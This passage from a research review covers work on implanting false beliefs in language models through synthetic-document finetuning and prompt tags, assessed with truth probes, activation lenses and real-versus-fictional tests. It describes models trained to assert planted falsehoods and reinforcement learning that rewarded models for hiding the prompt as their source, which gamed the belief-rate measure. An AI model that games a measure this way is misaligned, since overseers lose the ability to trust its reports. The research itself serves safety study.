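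Slocum and colleagues also point out that a probe can detect a false claim without the model disbelieving it. When they broke one of these probes down into simpler features, some responded to hypothetical scenarios and others to how ordinary a text seemed. Their synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than normal web text does, so the probe may have been detecting the style of the documents used to teach the model the claim.

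### Documents that admit they are false

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether a model trained on a claim labelled as false stores the label along with the claim. In one version, they opened every document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In a second, the warning also listed which parts were untrue, and a third version attributed the document to "Makebelievistan".

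The warnings weakened belief only in the egregious claims. Models trained on the more plausible ones still asserted them about as often as before. The models could understand the warnings, since they easily recognised the documents as false when asked whether to trust them. So a model can read that a claim is false, train on it, and later treat it as true. Training stored the claim's content in the weights in a usable form without also storing that the claim was false.

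Telling the model to pretend had a much larger effect. In this version, the researchers trained the model on conversations instead of documents. A system prompt described the false world, stated that it was false, and told the model to act as if it were true. When the researchers removed this prompt for the tests, the model no longer asserted any category of claim. A similar instruction at the top of documents completely blocked the egregious claims. Models still took up the more plausible ones, though they did worse when choosing between full descriptions of the true and false worlds.

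Slocum and colleagues suggest that when a model is told to pretend, training changes how it plays the role but not its normal answers. A simpler possibility is that the model may not have had to store the claim, because the system prompt contained the false description and the model could produce each training reply from it. Warnings in conversations, without the instruction to pretend, again affected only the egregious claims, but those warnings did not include the description. A fairer control would include the description in the conversations and omit the instruction.

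### Facts supplied through a tag

Document finetuning requires a new model for every claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that would believe any claim placed inside a tag in its system prompt. They finetuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, with each document's claim placed in the tag before it. They then tested the model on claims it had never trained on. The model could only get these claims from the prompt, and the tests checked whether it treated them as its own knowledge.

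Researchers built a bank of 10,280 false claims, each with a matching true one. Some of the training documents used true claims so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. The model's internal processing of the tagged true claims also provides a baseline for measuring how it processes the false ones.

The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of answers that follow the claim without ever citing the tag or the system prompt as the source, even in the model's reasoning. This rule is meant to separate using a fact from following an instruction. On simple questions about new claims, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The same language model wrote the training and test claims, which probably raised the rates after training. After training on 4,000 claims, the rate was about 0.6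 on false claims from two public datasets, compared with 0.76 on claims from the researchers' own collection.

The rule about citing made a large difference for Qwen3.6-27B. After similar training, this larger model followed about 90 percent of the claims, but it did so without citing the prompt at most 20 percent of the time. Its answers alone would have strongly suggested that it treated the claims as true.

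If a model stops mentioning the prompt, that is still limited evidence, because the model may have changed only what it reports. Given a tag with a false founding date, the smaller model's reasoning included "I remember that Apple was founded in 1995 by Bill Gates", even though the claim came from the tag and the model had never stored it.

### Reading falsity from the activations

Sutradhar and Roger therefore looked for signs of disbelief inside the model using a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a vector in a middle layer makes the model more likely to produce. At each reading, they took the ten strongest words and counted how many were on a list of English and Chinese terms for falsity, such as "wrong" and "mistaken". The table gives the average count over layers 16 to 28, when the model has just finished reading the tag.

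| Model | Claim in the tag | Falsity words per reading |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Finetuned on documents about one false claim | The same claim | 0.006 |
| Finetuned on documents about one false claim | False claims used for other models | 0.324 |
| Trained with the tag | New false claim | 0.013 |
| Trained with the tag | New true claim | 0.010 |

The original model produced about one falsity word for every two readings of a false claim, and almost none for a true one. In the model trained with the tag, the counts for true and false claims were nearly the same. The models finetuned on one claim still produced falsity words for other false claims, so a general loss of the signal does not explain the low count for their own claim.

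Training could also have changed the activations so that the lens no longer read them correctly. To test this, the researchers fitted a new lens to each trained model and got the same results. In another control, they placed the same false statements from Marks and Tegmark either inside the tag or elsewhere in the system prompt. In the trained models, the count was at most 0.01 inside the tag but 0.31 to 0.34 outside it, where the statements still produced some signs of disbelief. The model may treat tagged claims as true, or it may have learned not to assess whatever the tag contains.

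The tag-trained model's behaviour when challenged suggests that its belief is incomplete. It asserted a tagged falsehood and kept to it through two rebuttals in 47 percent of conversations, compared with 0.6 percent for the original model. On questions that assumed the true fact, models finetuned on documents about a single claim did better than the tag-trained model in every category. The internal count did not predict which claims the tag-trained model would defend (correlation +0.03, 95 percent confidence interval −0.20 to 0.26).

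### When the measure becomes the target

The model trained with the tag still cited the prompt more often than the researchers wanted, so they added reinforcement learning. They rewarded answers that followed the claim and didn't mention the tag or the system prompt as its source. This raised the belief rate, and on some tests it matched that of models finetuned on a single claim.

Sutradhar and Roger warn that the extra training makes the belief rate harder to trust. Before it, an answer that did not cite the prompt was some evidence that the model treated the claim as its own knowledge. Afterwards, the model might not cite the prompt because the researchers had rewarded it for leaving the citation out. The score can therefore rise without any change in how firmly the model holds the claim.

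In one early failed attempt, the reward allowed indirect references to the prompt. The share of answers that followed the claim reached 0.95, but of those that answered direct questions, 78 to 93 percent still cited the prompt. In another failed run, with a higher learning rate, the model almost stopped writing out its reasoning, and its belief rate reached 1.0.

Measures that the reward did not directly target are more informative. After reinforcement learning, the model kept to its claim through both rebuttals in 55 percent of conversations, up from 47 percent. The falsity count now also had some predictive value, because the model gave up claims with higher counts more often (correlation −0.37). Neither result proves that the model believes its claims.

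### Real or fictional?

Implanting one falsehood can also change how a model judges things that the documents never mention. Sutradhar and Roger tested this with a sentence completion. They asked whether something was real or fictional, started the model's answer with "It is", and compared the probabilities of the two possible next words:

*p*(*e*) = *P*("real") / [*P*("real") + *P*("fictional")]

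They averaged *p* over three wordings and three system prompts. Each fictional item had a real counterpart of the same type, so that the subject matter could not explain a difference. For example, they paired an invented mineral, orrenite, with olivine, and the invented Ondari River with the Irrawaddy. A second set paired well-known fiction with real things, such as Hogwarts with Eton College. Each set had 24 pairs. The separation score is the average *p* for the real items minus the average for the fictional ones, so 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none.

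| Fictional items | Model | *p* for real items | *p* for fictional items | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known fiction | Original | 0.994 | 0.002 | 0.992 |
| Well-known fiction | Finetuned on one false claim | 0.988 | 0.063 | 0.925 |
| Well-known fiction | Trained with the tag | 0.994 | 0.009 | 0.985 |
| Invented | Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Invented | Finetuned on one false claim | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
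| Invented | Trained with the tag | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The rows for finetuning on one false claim are averages over 25 models, each trained on a different claim. For invented items, separation fell from 0.938 to 0.620, entirely because the models became much more likely to treat fictional items such as orrenite as real. They still classified real items such as olivine as real with high confidence.

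Finetuning damaged the models' judgments about what is real, with little sign of damage to memory. The models still recognised the real items, and they mostly still recognised Hogwarts as fiction, which they could do by recalling what Hogwarts is, but they had nothing to recall about orrenite. The original model seems to have treated an unfamiliar name as a sign of fiction, and finetuning weakened that habit. One plausible reason is that synthetic documents present many unfamiliar names as real. For example, the description behind one of Slocum and colleagues' claims cites a Dr. Elena Marconi and a hedge fund called Aurelius Capital.

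The original model may score highly only by checking for familiarity, as truth probes may when tested on invented statements. Testing it on real things discovered or founded after its training would help to show whether this is the case.

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports that finetuning a model on documents about a false claim made it harder for a probe to separate unrelated true and false statements. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the gap between the average probe scores of true and false statements fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78, depending on the claim, mostly because true statements scored lower. In a 3-billion-weight model, the gap shrank because false statements scored higher. Retraining the probe did not remove the effect.

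It is less clear that falsehood caused it. Finetuning on travel bookings or ordinary assistant conversations left the gap in the larger model unchanged, but finetuning on mathematics problems narrowed it to 0.75. The test also used only 40 statements. A better control would use synthetic documents about true claims, written in the same style. Tian and Rizoiu had such a control. After training on false capitals, their model scored 4.39 points lower on the MMLU exam questions than it had before any of this training, but only 0.31 points lower than a copy trained on true capitals, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the drop therefore came from the additional training itself rather than from the false content.

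### Imitation or belief?

Even if all these results hold, the models may only have learned to imitate a believer very thoroughly. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?*, which replicates some early results on synthetic document finetuning, says the main difficulty is measurement. It argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that are simple to check. The models in the guessing game fit that description, since they named one capital and acted mostly on another.

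The best way to check whether a model with an implanted fact is only pretending is to compare it with a model known to be pretending. Slocum and colleagues instructed an unmodified Llama to pretend that each claim was true. It did well on direct questions, but its score fell when they also told it to examine its reasoning. They then set up situations in which the false answer would cause real harm. The pretending model often returned to the truth, while the model finetuned on documents stuck much more often to its subtle false claims and its claims about events before the knowledge cutoff. Ordinary pretence therefore leaves signs that most of the plausible implants did not show.

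The researchers also asked finetuned models to name a false claim they had recently been trained on. When the researchers left out the measures that kept the claim from coming up in unrelated conversations, the models sometimes named it correctly. But they named it about as often when asked for a true claim they had recently learned. The claim was prominent in the models' activations, but there was no sign that they had marked it as false.

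Agreement among the tests matters because a claim can pass one and fail another. Prompted claims passed the ordinary truth probe and influenced related reasoning, but the model abandoned them when challenged. It mostly maintained the subtle falsehoods when challenged, but a probe trained to detect implanted facts could still identify them. Among the false facts that contradicted something the model had stored, only some of the before-cutoff events passed every kind of test. The tests are not fully independent, because the same documents shaped both the answers and the activations. The models were fairly weak by current standards, so a more capable one might notice contradictions that they missed.

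If belief is defined operationally, a model that imitated belief in every answer, inference and activation would believe. The objection that the model is merely imitating matters only if imitation and belief would produce different results in some situation. For the claim about gravity, asking the model to critique the text is enough to reveal a difference. For plausible recent events, the most effective way to make the model give up the false claim was to show it a document with the full true account, which would also change a sincere believer's mind.
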